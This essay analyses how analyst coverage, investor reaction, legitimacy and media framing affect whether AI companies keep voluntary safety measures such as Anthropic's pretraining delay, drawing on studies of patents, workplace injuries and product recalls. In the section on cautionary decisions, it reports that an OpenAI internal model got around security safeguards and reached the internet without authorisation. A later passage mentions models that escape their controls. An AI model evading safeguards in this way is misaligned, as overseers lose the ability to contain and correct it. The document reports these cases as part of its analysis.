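# How Market and Media Narratives Shape Whether AI Safety Decisions Survive

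## Cautious decisions at AI companies and who can undo them

For safety reasons, companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes postpone training a new model, keep a finished one from the public, or promise in writing to observe some limit. Many of these steps are voluntary, so the company that takes one can usually reverse it. Analysts, investors, journalists and campaigners publicly explain what the step means, and their explanations can change how much it hurts the company and how likely the company is to stick to it. Scholars have studied parts of this process at ordinary companies for decades, but the AI cases are few and recent.

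On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large AI model. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress fell short. Eleven days earlier, the company had gone public, raising $81 billion. Who could make Anthropic start training early, and why would they?

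### Cautionary decisions and their survival

A cautionary decision is one in which an AI company delays, restricts or stops something for safety reasons and gives up something of value by doing so. Postponing a launch because the product does not work yet doesn't count, because the company has given up nothing for safety.

One kind of cautious decision is to delay training, which OpenAI did before Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without authorisation. A company can also restrict a release. Anthropic postponed some product launches along with its training run, according to *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026). A company can also forbid certain uses, such as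 customers building its model into weapons, or make a written commitment about future conduct. For example, Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule that its researchers must wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier" before they use that model to make later models more capable.

A cautious decision can take staff away from other work as well as delay a launch. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to safety projects, including work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, describes the transfer as part of the same package as the delay.

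Survival means whether a company keeps a cautionary decision as announced. Four outcomes are possible, and the Anthropic delay can illustrate each of them:

- The company keeps the decision. Pretraining starts in January, or later if Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safety work.
- The company shortens it, and pretraining starts in December.
- The company reinterprets it. The wording stands while the practice changes. Anthropic might begin a large training run in December and class it as an experiment, or conclude that a new model does not advance the frontier and so needs no 14-day wait.
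- The company reverses it, openly or by simply carrying on as if it had never announced a delay.

A delay has survived if it ends on the terms the company stated. Whether a decision survives is separate from whether it was wise. A company may have good reason to reverse one, for example when tests show that a danger was smaller than its staff feared, and it may keep a promise that protects nobody. Reinterpretation is the hardest outcome for outsiders to spot, because the company usually decides what its own words cover.

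### Who holds the power and who supplies the means

In most companies, the chief executive makes cautious decisions of this kind and can reverse them. The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board, so whoever controls a majority of the votes can change the policy by replacing directors.

Anthropic has arranged these powers unusually. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, states that a trust of financially disinterested outsiders can elect most of the board, while the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he lists this among its main lessons. On either reading, the people who bought shares in November do not have enough votes to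 reverse the delay.

Outside opinion can still matter, because a company needs things its controllers do not own. It depends on investors for money, staff for skill, customers for revenue, and governments for contracts and permissions. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. With bills of that size ahead, even founders whom nobody can outvote have reason to care what lenders, shareholders and customers think of them.

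### Legitimacy

These suppliers judge, among other things, whether the company is behaving as such a company should. Sociologists call this legitimacy. The standard treatment, *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), defines an action as legitimate when people generally perceive or assume it to be desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms, values and beliefs of their society. Most later research has followed this definition, according to *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review that Suchman co-wrote. Deephouse and Suchman later advised scholars to drop "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation and status. The narrower definition fits safety decisions well, since a shareholder may dislike a six-week delay and still regard it as a proper thing for Anthropic to do.

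Legitimacy matters because most people and firms will deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate. Deephouse and colleagues cite studies in which non-profits in Toronto with endorsements and ties to other organisations survived at higher rates. They add that an organisation whose legitimacy is under debate has less freedom and is watched more closely. These findings are about whole organisations, but it is reasonable to extend them to a single decision, since people also judge particular practices and structures.

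Pragmatic legitimacy, one of three forms Suchman distinguished, rests on the audience's self-interest. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes treats misbehaving AI agents as an investment risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation and a loss of trust among corporate customers. An investor who agrees has a selfish reason to approve of a safety delay. Self-interest can also make investors less favorable to caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility in June that some investors would value the stock lower for that reason.

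Moral legitimacy depends on whether people think the action is right, whatever they gain or lose by it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which has been studying how to slow AI development, called Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. By that standard a six-week delay is not cautious enough, whereas one would expect a disappointed shareholder to call it too cautious.

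Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand, or so familiar that nobody thinks to question it. Anthropic describes its ownership structure as "novel". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, made it less strange to readers by comparing it with arrangements they already knew, including the New York Times's. OpenAI's pause in September may also have made Anthropic's pause in November easier to understand, since a second delay needs less explanation than the first.

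Companies cannot simply manufacture this approval. In *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation*, Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warned that organisations that pursue it too visibly risk "protesting too much" and looking manipulative. Anthropic's warnings and its support for regulation have met that reaction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September forerunner of the November essay, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that they have drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit oneself.

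### Framing

Most investors and customers learn of a safety decision from a headline, an analyst's note or a post, whose writer chose what to include. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the usual definition of that choice. To frame something is to pick out some aspects of it and make them easier to notice and remember, in a way that favours a particular reading. Writers can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement, recommend a remedy, or do several of these at once.

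Entman illustrates the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this description, only 22% chose the certain option.

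Writers can describe the same model delay in different ways. In Amodei's account, AI capabilities are outrunning safety work, and the remedy is to slow down. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported the same facts under the question of whether anyone else would do the same. A reader who starts from that question may focus on Anthropic's rivals and see the danger in Anthropic slowing down alone. That reader may then want either a rule that binds every company or an early end to the delay.

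The information a frame omits can matter as much as the information it includes. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, because they interpret what they read through beliefs they already hold. A count of hostile headlines about a delay is therefore evidence of how journalists covered it, but researchers still have to show what investors or directors did in response.

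### From a public account to a reversal

These ideas suggest a causal chain. A company makes a cautious decision, and people inside and outside the company describe it publicly. Their accounts affect how much the company can get of something it needs, such as money, recruits or goodwill. The people with power over the decision then respond, perhaps by standing firm. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For example, readers may ignore the story, or founders with secure voting control may accept a loss that would alarm another company's directors.

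A cautious decision lasts as long as the people in power expect less harm from keeping it (K) than from reversing it (R). K includes lost sales and falling behind competitors. R includes the danger the decision was meant to reduce, as well as resignations, broken trust and guilt.

Narratives can affect both K and R. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a persuasive story that rivals are using the time to pull ahead raises directors' estimate of K, even if no rival is doing so. If investors believe the story and sell, K itself rises. A public promise raises R because breaking it would itself be news. Those in power can also act on a story before anyone tells it. A board that expects to read "Anthropic falls behind" next month may reverse the decision before any customer leaves.

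The claim that a cautious decision survives only if keeping it doesn't cost too much is nearly a truism unless somebody measures the costs independently. Inferring from a reversal that the costs were too high only describes the reversal again. A useful test needs separate evidence about share prices, departures, contracts or directors' own forecasts.

The chain can favour caution too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, Amodei writes, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks such effects are very strong and says that customers and the media sometimes produce similar ones. Amodei is an interested party, however, and gives no figures. In *On Dario's Second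 Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but warns that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other employers about how much it matters in recruiting.

### Decisions that leave no trace

The survival of cautious decisions is hard to study, mainly because the public record contains only the decisions that companies announced. If an executive considers a delay, imagines how investors would react and drops the idea, the company issues no press release and its share price doesn't move. If ten companies consider a delay, seven abandon it for fear of the market, and the other three announce theirs and see them through, a researcher working from public records would find a survival rate of 100%. The researcher might then infer that markets tolerate caution, even though fear of the market stopped seven of the ten delays.

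Entman describes a similar case in politics. Before the Gulf War of 1991, leading American politicians tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. News coverage therefore compared going to war immediately with trying sanctions first and probably going to war later. Because negotiation got no publicity, it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A longer pause at an AI company could drop out of discussion in the same way if everyone who might propose it assumes it is out of the question.

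The public record also over-represents conflict. Deephouse and colleagues quote the organisation theorists Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who observed that legitimacy is easier to recognise by its absence, because illegitimate activities attract comment and attack. The business press may likewise cover a disputed restriction heavily and never mention one that everyone accepts.

Companies also seldom say why they reversed a decision, and what they do say depends on the audience. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety when addressing investors, and that it would not slow frontier development on its own. A month later the company announced a delay that did not depend on any rival. Mowshowitz also observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that circumstances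 can force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. If pretraining begins in January, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had finished the safety work it wanted or its leaders had become too worried about competitors to wait.

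## What analyst coverage does to managers' choices

Sell-side analysts work for banks and brokers and publish forecasts and ratings on listed companies for investors. When a listed company announces a safety delay, they are often among the first to estimate its financial impact. Economists have measured how analysts affect managers, mostly through patents and workplace injuries. Their results conflict, partly because an analyst both sets targets for a company and monitors its behavior.

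### How an analyst puts a price on a delay

An analyst starts with a model, usually a spreadsheet that projects a company's revenue and costs. Suppose an AI company has one billion shares. The analyst expects revenue of $20 billion next year and costs of $18 billion, which leaves earnings of $2 billion, or $2.00 a share. Similar companies trade at about 40 times their yearly earnings, so the analyst multiplies $2.00 by 40 and publishes a price target of $80. The shares trade at $70 today, so the analyst rates them "buy".

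The company then announces that it will hold back a finished model for several months. The analyst moves $500 million of revenue into the following year but leaves costs unchanged, because the company still has to pay for staff and data centres. Expected earnings fall to $1.50 a share and the price target falls to $60, so the rating may drop to "sell". The company has only postponed the revenue, yet the calculation takes a quarter off its value. A careful analyst would avoid this by valuing the company on a later year's earnings. Neither calculation accounts for the accident that the delay might prevent, unless the analyst adds it.

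Data firms collect the forecasts of all the analysts who follow a company and average them into a consensus. On results day, investors compare the company's actual earnings with the consensus, and even a small miss can sharply lower the share price. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed the consensus for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

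Managers have some influence over the consensus forecast because they can guide analysts towards a figure they expect to meet. A company that announces a delay early gives analysts time to lower their forecasts and may still meet the consensus when it reports. Any fall in its share price would then come on the day it announces the delay.

### Whom analysts work for

Investors rarely pay for individual research notes. The bank that employs the analyst earns money from trading and from underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. If an analyst rates a company "sell", the bank may lose that company's business. Analysts also tend to stop covering companies that do badly or seem unlikely to need an underwriter.

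These incentives push analysts towards optimism. Stanford's business school reported that Maureen McNichols, an accounting professor there, had documented this optimism (Stanford GSB, 2001). It gave profit as one reason analysts were reluctant to pass on bad news. Soon afterwards Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated Merrill Lynch and then other leading investment banks, and exposed analysts' conflicts of interest. A 2003 settlement put barriers between research and underwriting. In *The Securities Analyst as Agent*, the legal scholars Fisch and Sale responded to press reports of bias and self-dealing by rethinking how the law should regulate analysts.

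One safeguard is the quiet period after a company first sells shares to the public, when analysts at the underwriting banks must stay silent about the company so that they cannot promote shares their bank has just sold. US brokerage rules have set a minimum of ten days, and banks have customarily waited 25. Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days after going public. If its underwriters followed the custom, their analysts were still silent then, and the first commentary was left to analysts elsewhere and to journalists.

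Once the underwriters' analysts start publishing, they have a reason to favour a client, so a favourable note about a safety delay is weak evidence that investors approve of it. An unfavourable note is more informative because the analyst had something to lose by writing it.

### What executives would give up to meet a target

The best-known evidence on how managers respond to forecasts is a survey of 401 senior financial executives, most of them at American companies, in autumn 2003. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006) combined its results with 22 interviews in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*. They asked what a company might do if it seemed about to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% of the executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even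 if the company lost some value as a result. Separately, 78% would give up value for smoother earnings.

The executives said a small miss matters so much because investors assume that any well-run company can find a few extra cents when it needs them, so a company that misses must have used up its reserves. One finance chief compared a miss to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds more behind the walls. Executives also feared for their careers, which motivated them much more than bonuses did. One told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job," and more than three-quarters agreed that concern for the management team's outside reputation helped explain why they tried to meet targets.

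Graham and colleagues also asked the executives how likely a hypothetical company would be to take on a project that would reduce this quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, when analysts expect $1.90. The project is worth doing, because it would return 16% at ordinary risk and the company's capital costs 12%.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
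|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row. The chance of going ahead drops by 21 percentage points when the project would make the company miss the consensus. It falls further in the last row, where the company will miss badly whatever it does. This surprised the researchers, because the chance should recover there if the consensus alone drove the choice. Executives seem to dislike reporting lower earnings in general, as well as missing a forecast.

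*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005), the journal version of the survey, breaks the answers down by type of company. When the project would make the company miss analysts' consensus forecast, technology companies put the chance of going ahead at 51%, against 61% for others. Companies with many analysts gave almost the same answer as companies with few, 58% against 60%. Executives at private companies also answered much like those at listed ones, although most private companies have no consensus to miss. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that managers will sacrifice value to meet a target than that more analyst coverage makes them more likely to do so. Only about one in ten of the people approached replied, and Graham and colleagues caution that the answers record what executives believe, not what they have done.

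### Why researchers study brokers that close

Comparing companies that have many analysts with companies that have few does not by itself show what effect analysts have, because analysts choose which companies to cover. If companies with more analysts produce fewer inventions, the analysts may have discouraged invention, or they may prefer mature companies that had little left to invent.

To measure how analyst coverage affects managers' choices, researchers need companies that lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to the company itself. This happens when a broker closes its research department because its own business is doing badly, or when two brokers that cover the same company merge, since they usually dismiss one of the two analysts. Researchers can then compare the change in these companies with the change in similar companies that did not lose an analyst this way, a method called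 difference-in-differences.

The main study of this kind is *The Dark Side of Analyst Coverage* by He and Tian (2012), published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2013. They found 59 brokers that disappeared, 17 through closure and 42 through merger, and counted patents in the two years before and after each event.

| | Patents a year before | Patents a year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
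| Companies that lost an analyst | 12.3 | 11.5 | −0.81 |
| Similar companies that did not | 14.4 | 11.6 | −2.84 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 2.03 |

Patents fell in both groups, because most of the brokers disappeared between 1999 and 2001, when the dot-com bubble burst. The companies that lost an analyst had 6.6% fewer patents than before, while the others had 19.7% fewer. He and Tian attribute the 13.1 percentage point gap to losing an analyst.

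That conclusion holds only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had no broker disappeared. He and Tian matched the companies on industry, size, past patents and many other traits, and patents in the two groups had followed similar paths for three years beforehand. Still, the whole effect comes from the steep fall among the comparison companies. If the dot-com crash hit those companies harder for a reason the matching didn't account for, He and Tian would be wrong to attribute the difference to analysts.

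### Analysts and innovation

He and Tian also studied American listed companies in general, using 33,521 yearly observations from 1993 to 2005. An increase from two analysts to just over nine was associated with 10.2% fewer patents the next year and 22.8% fewer five years later. Other inventors also cited the remaining patents less often, which suggests those patents mattered less. The widening gap is consistent with the idea that managers under pressure first cut the projects that would take longest to produce returns.

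The size of the effect is doubtful. In the broker experiment, losing one analyst made more difference than seven analysts do in the general comparison. Some of that gap may be real, since the effect was largest at companies that lost their only analyst, but either the experiment overstates the effect or the general comparison understates it. The direction has better support, because He and Tian found that the strength of the effect varied as their explanation predicts. It was stronger at companies about to narrowly miss a forecast, and weaker at companies whose managers were hard to dismiss or whose big shareholders studied the business closely and held for the long term. After a miss, share prices also fell further at companies with more analysts.

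Safety work is like the research in this study in that a company pays for it now and benefits later, if at all. But fewer patents are not necessarily a loss. He and Tian point out that nobody can observe the right amount of long-term investment, so analysts may have stopped some managers from wasting money. They also stress that they measured a net effect, in which the pressure analysts put on managers outweighs any help they give by explaining research to investors.

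In *Firms' Innovation Strategy under the Shadow of Analyst Coverage*, Guo, Pérez-Castrillo and Toldrà-Simats (2017) tried to separate the pressure analysts put on managers from the help they provide. They studied 3,457 American companies from 1990 to 2012. Their reasoning starts from an accounting rule that requires a company to subtract research spending from earnings in the year it spends the money. If the company instead buys another company for its inventions, it can usually record the purchase as an asset, so that year's earnings barely change. Outsiders can also judge a purchase more easily than secret in-house research. Analyst coverage would therefore be expected to discourage in-house research and encourage purchases.

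The results fit that prediction. When a company went from one analyst to two, it became 4.4 percentage points more likely to cut research spending and 3.9 points more likely to buy another company, in a sample where about 15% of companies made an acquisition in a given year. The companies it bought also had more patents. Once Guo and colleagues accounted for research spending, acquisitions and investments in start-ups, analysts no longer had a significant effect on patents. This does not refute He and Tian, because research spending and acquisitions are routes by which analysts could affect patents, and accounting for them removes much of the effect they set out to measure. Guo and colleagues also found that companies that cut research when they had more analysts went on to produce more patents, which suggests that some of what they cut was waste.

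Wang, Liu and Luo (2025) found the opposite in China. Their paper, *Analyst Coverage and Corporate Innovation*, also studied companies that lost an analyst when a broker merged or closed. These companies invested less in innovation, and the quantity and quality of their innovations both declined. Wang and colleagues read the analysts' reports and traced the decline to the loss of analysts who had written about innovation. Without them, investors knew less about the companies, and the companies had more trouble raising money. The effects were concentrated in companies that outsiders already knew little about.

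Losing an analyst thus seems to have protected innovation in the United States but harmed it in China. One plausible reason is that American investors had other ways to learn about a company, so an extra analyst gave them little new information but still put pressure on managers. An AI company's safety work is probably closer to the Chinese case, since outsiders see little of it. By that reasoning, an analyst who wrote knowledgeably about safety could make it easier for a company to be cautious, while another forecast of next quarter's revenue would not.

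### Analysts and workplace safety

Research on workplace injuries is more relevant to cautionary decisions, because it studies managers who trade safety directly against output. The data come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which surveyed about 80,000 workplaces a year until funding cuts ended the programme in 2011.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates by how companies' earnings measured up to the analyst consensus, focusing on companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. Companies that land this close to the forecast have often strained to reach it, while those that miss by a wide margin probably could not have reached it anyway. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*,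 the sample contained 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace observations from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a company met or narrowly beat its forecast. In the median workplace of such a company, about one employee in 24 had a recorded injury in a year, compared with one in 27 elsewhere.

Caskey and Ozel think that these companies made employees work harder and spent less on safety. Injuries rose with output per employee and with cuts in discretionary spending, from which the researchers had to infer safety spending because companies do not publish it separately. They had no equivalent of a broker closing, so companies that just meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways they could not measure. But the link was weaker where injuries had worse consequences for managers: in states with expensive accident insurance, in industries with strong unions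 and at companies that depended on government contracts. That pattern is easier to explain if managers were making a trade-off than if the link were a coincidence. UCLA Anderson Review lists later studies with similar results for other harms. Companies that just met or beat forecasts were nearly 14% more likely to cheat workers of pay, and American companies close to their forecasts released 15% more toxic substances.

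Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used the same injury data and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They compared injuries with the number of analysts following each company, using 31,336 yearly observations of workplaces belonging to 1,856 companies. In their simplest model, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of companies by number of analysts was associated with 16.4% fewer injuries. The estimated effect varied about fourfold across their models, but having more analysts was associated with fewer injuries in all of them.

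They then studied 16 broker closures and mergers. After a company lost coverage, injury rates at its workplaces were 33.2% higher than at comparable workplaces. A company usually loses only one analyst when a broker disappears, and it is hard to believe that this raises injuries by a third. The estimate for patents was also suspiciously large, and this one rests on few events.

Bradley and colleagues have some evidence of how analysts could have this effect. Companies followed by more analysts spent more on safety and were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it. Their managers and analysts were also more likely to discuss safety on quarterly earnings calls. Analysts sometimes put injury rates in their notes. In January 2017, one at Morgan Stanley praised the manufacturer TE Connectivity for cutting recorded incidents from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees in four years. Injuries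 cost companies money through lawsuits, fines and lost output, so analysts have a financial reason to follow them, and the researchers don't assume that they also care about workers.

Both findings can be true, because the two teams measured different things. Caskey and Ozel measured how close a company came to its target, which changes from one results day to the next, while Bradley and colleagues measured how many analysts followed the company. A company with twenty analysts may be safer than one with two in most years but still neglect safety in a quarter when it is a cent short of its target. Bradley and colleagues checked this by including both measures in the same analysis, and found that injuries were higher at companies that just met their forecasts and that the benefit of having more analysts remained.

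It is unclear which effect is larger overall. When a private equity firm takes a listed company private, the company loses both its analysts and its quarterly consensus forecast. Bradley and colleagues and UCLA Anderson Review both cite research in which injuries fell after such buyouts. This suggests that pressure to meet the consensus had raised injuries more than analysts' scrutiny had reduced them, although the new owners may also have wanted a clean safety record before reselling the company.

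### Companies that fit no category

Analysts could also hurt an unusual company by ignoring it. Most analysts specialise in one industry. In 1999 the sociologist Ezra Zuckerman argued that investors rely on analysts to work out what kind of business a company is. A company that calls itself a software business but attracts no software analysts confuses investors, who pay less for its shares. Zuckerman studied American companies from 1985 to 1994 and found that those not covered by analysts from their own industries traded at lower prices. Scholars call this the illegitimacy discount.

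The evidence for the discount is weak, which is one reason not to apply the idea to an AI company that sells software like its competitors but says its safety mission will sometimes lead it to hold that software back. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, repeated the study with the original author's help and could not reproduce two of its three sets of results. They traced the discrepancy to a coding error in the original and to differences between sets of analyst data. The results also did not hold under other reasonable assumptions or in a later period.

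Even if the discount were real, it would depend on a company's industry, not its purpose. Anthropic sells AI models to businesses, and technology analysts would probably cover it, so Zuckerman's theory would predict no discount. Investors who pay less for a public benefit corporation because they expect lower profits understand what kind of company it is.

### What carries over to AI companies

A safety measure at an AI company is probably most at risk when the company is slightly short of a number that investors are waiting for. That number may be revenue rather than earnings if the company is growing fast. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives at younger and unprofitable companies gave earnings less importance. A company that has never listed its shares usually has no consensus forecast to miss, so these studies provide little evidence about decisions at AI companies that were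 still private.

Analysts' pressure also depends on what kind of caution a company chooses. Holding back a finished model loses revenue while most costs continue. Delaying a training run can raise short-term earnings, because the company must deduct research spending immediately and the new model would not have brought in revenue that quarter anyway. The saving is smaller if the company has already committed to paying for the computing power. Executives under pressure may welcome such a delay. In the 2005 version of the survey, 72% of executives at technology companies said they would postpone a project to meet an earnings target, compared with 53% elsewhere. An AI company could postpone training to improve its results and describe the decision as a safety measure.

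The good that analysts do for workplace safety is harder to transfer to AI. Analysts can track injuries because injuries are common and companies have to record them. The median workplace in the study by Bradley and colleagues had 145 employees and eight recorded cases a year, enough for a manager or an analyst to notice when things get worse. An AI catastrophe might happen only once at a given company, or never. If one company has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.2% chance, the second is twice as dangerous. But after ten years, the first has a 99% chance of a clean record and the second has a 98% chance, so no analyst could tell from their records which is more dangerous.

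AI companies could count lesser events, such as security breaches or models that escape their controls, and analysts could follow those numbers. The numbers would be useful only if every company counted the same way and nobody could improve a score by redefining an incident. Even injury counts can stop being comparable when definitions change. OSHA revised its rules for recording injuries in 2002, and Bradley and colleagues had to leave out all the earlier years as a result.

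## How investors read a voluntary safety measure

Product recalls are the best-studied case of companies acting on safety at their own expense. As with an AI company's safety delay, managers usually know more about the danger than outsiders do, and investors respond to the announcement within days. Researchers call a recall proactive if the company starts it before anyone reports an accident, and passive if the company waits for injuries or a regulator's order. If investors punish caution, share prices should fall more after proactive recalls than after passive ones.

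### How an event study works

An event study measures how news, such as a product recall, affects a company's share price. Because share prices also move for unrelated reasons, it estimates the return the share would have had without the news and subtracts that from the actual return. If a carmaker's shares fall 2% on the day of a recall and similar shares fall just as far, the recall probably cost the carmaker's shareholders nothing. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that the method assumes investors are rational, so prices reflect an event immediately. If so, a few days of prices are enough to measure the effect.

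Researchers first work out how the share normally behaves. Most use the market model:

R = a + b × Rm + e

R is the share's return on a given day and Rm is the whole market's. The number a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, b measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and e is the remaining noise. In *The financial impact of product recall announcements in China*, Zhao, Li and Flynn (2013) estimated a and b for each company from 120 trading days of prices. They stopped ten trading days before the announcement so that the recall could not affect the estimates.

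The abnormal return (AR) is the part of the share's return that the model does not predict:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

News may leak early or arrive after the market closes, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return. They divide this total by the movement that noise alone typically produces over the same number of days. If the result, called t, is above about 2 or below about -2, chance alone would produce so large a movement less than about one time in twenty, and researchers call the effect significant.

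In an invented example, a kettle maker worth $10 billion recalls a kettle. Its past prices give a = 0.02% and b = 1.2, with typical daily noise of 1.6%.

| | Day of the recall | Next day |
|---|---|---|
| Market return | +1.00% | −0.50% |
| Expected return (0.02% + 1.2 × market return) | +1.22% | −0.58% |
| Actual return | −1.50% | −0.90% |
| Abnormal return | −2.72% | −0.32% |

The two-day cumulative abnormal return is −3.04%, a loss of about $304 million. Noise over two days is typically 1.6% × √2, or 2.26%, so the t-statistic is −3.04 ÷ 2.26, or about −1.3. The loss is therefore too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

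Researchers address this by averaging across many recalls. With 100 similar recalls on unrelated dates, the noise in the average is ten times smaller, so an average fall of 0.5% would be significant. A single company's announcement would have to move this share by about 4.5% in two days to be significant, which makes the effect of one AI company's delay hard to measure.

An event study also compares the announcement with a day on which nothing happened. But managers who know about a defect must choose between announcing it now and perhaps having to announce it later, and the abnormal return does not show what waiting would have cost.

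### Evidence that early recalls cost more

In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?*, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) studied recalls of American consumer products from 1996 to 2007. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis report a sample of 153 recalls in *Product Recall*, their review of the marketing research. Shares fell by an abnormal 0.59% on the day of a proactive recall, which was statistically significant, and rose by an insignificant 0.1% or so on the day of a passive one. Zhao and colleagues report only 24 proactive and 65 passive recalls for the same study, but almost the same loss for the proactive ones.

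Chen and colleagues argue that investors cannot inspect the defect, so they judge it by what the company does. Recalling a product before anyone has complained is expensive, so investors infer that managers must have seen something alarming, and they expect large losses that the company has not yet disclosed. On this account, investors are reacting to what the speed of the recall suggests about the severity of the problem, not to responsible behaviour as such.

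A later study of 380 American recalls suggests the same. Astvansh and colleagues report that companies with a chief marketing officer started recalls sooner and had fewer harmful incidents, yet shareholders punished their recalls more. Those companies may also have had more valuable brands to lose, so speed may not explain the harsher reaction.

Comparing the two kinds of recall on the day of the announcement can be misleading, because investors may already know about the injuries by the time a company makes a passive recall. Imagine two companies with the same defect. The first recalls the product at once and its shares fall 0.6%. The second waits, loses 1% when newspapers report the injuries, and loses nothing more when it finally announces a recall. An event study of the two announcements would show a loss only for the first company, although the second company's shareholders lost more.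 Chen and colleagues also found that shares did better after recalls of more hazardous products, which the reviewers call surprising but which would make sense if the worst dangers were already in the news.

### Evidence that they do not

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in China, in a study of 42 recalls by listed companies between 2002 and early 2011. Shares barely moved on the day of the announcement but fell by an abnormal 2.21% the next day. Because some shares are more volatile than others, the researchers divided each abnormal return by the share's usual volatility. The average was −0.45 for the 19 proactive recalls and −1.10 for the 23 passive ones. The difference was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1, meaning that chance would produce such a gap less than one time in ten).

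Zhao and colleagues suggest that Chinese investors see proactive companies as responsible and well run. But nearly all the car recalls in their sample were proactive, and every recall of food, drugs or electronics was passive. The passive group included milk containing melamine, an industrial chemical, and pork containing a banned additive, both of which can kill. Investors may have been reacting to the contaminated food, regardless of how the company handled the recall.

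Bernon, Bastl and colleagues (*Product recalls*, 2018) assembled a larger and more varied sample of 296 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* covered from 2005 to 2014. Over three days, the companies lost an average of 1.87%. Companies lost 1.1% after proactive recalls and 2.5% after passive ones, but returns varied so widely within each group that the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.372).

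This doesn't show that strategy is irrelevant, because the sample was too small or too mixed to settle the question. A rough calculation from the published averages and their margins of error suggests that proactive recalls could have cost anything from 3.4 percentage points less than passive ones to 0.6 points more. The 0.6-point figure is close to the gap Chen and colleagues found.

The severity of the danger made a much clearer difference. Shares fell 6.7% when the product could kill or badly injure someone, 1.1% when it could cause a lesser injury and 0.5% when it had only broken a rule. A few very large losses pulled the mean loss up to $363 million, but half the companies lost less than $56 million or gained.

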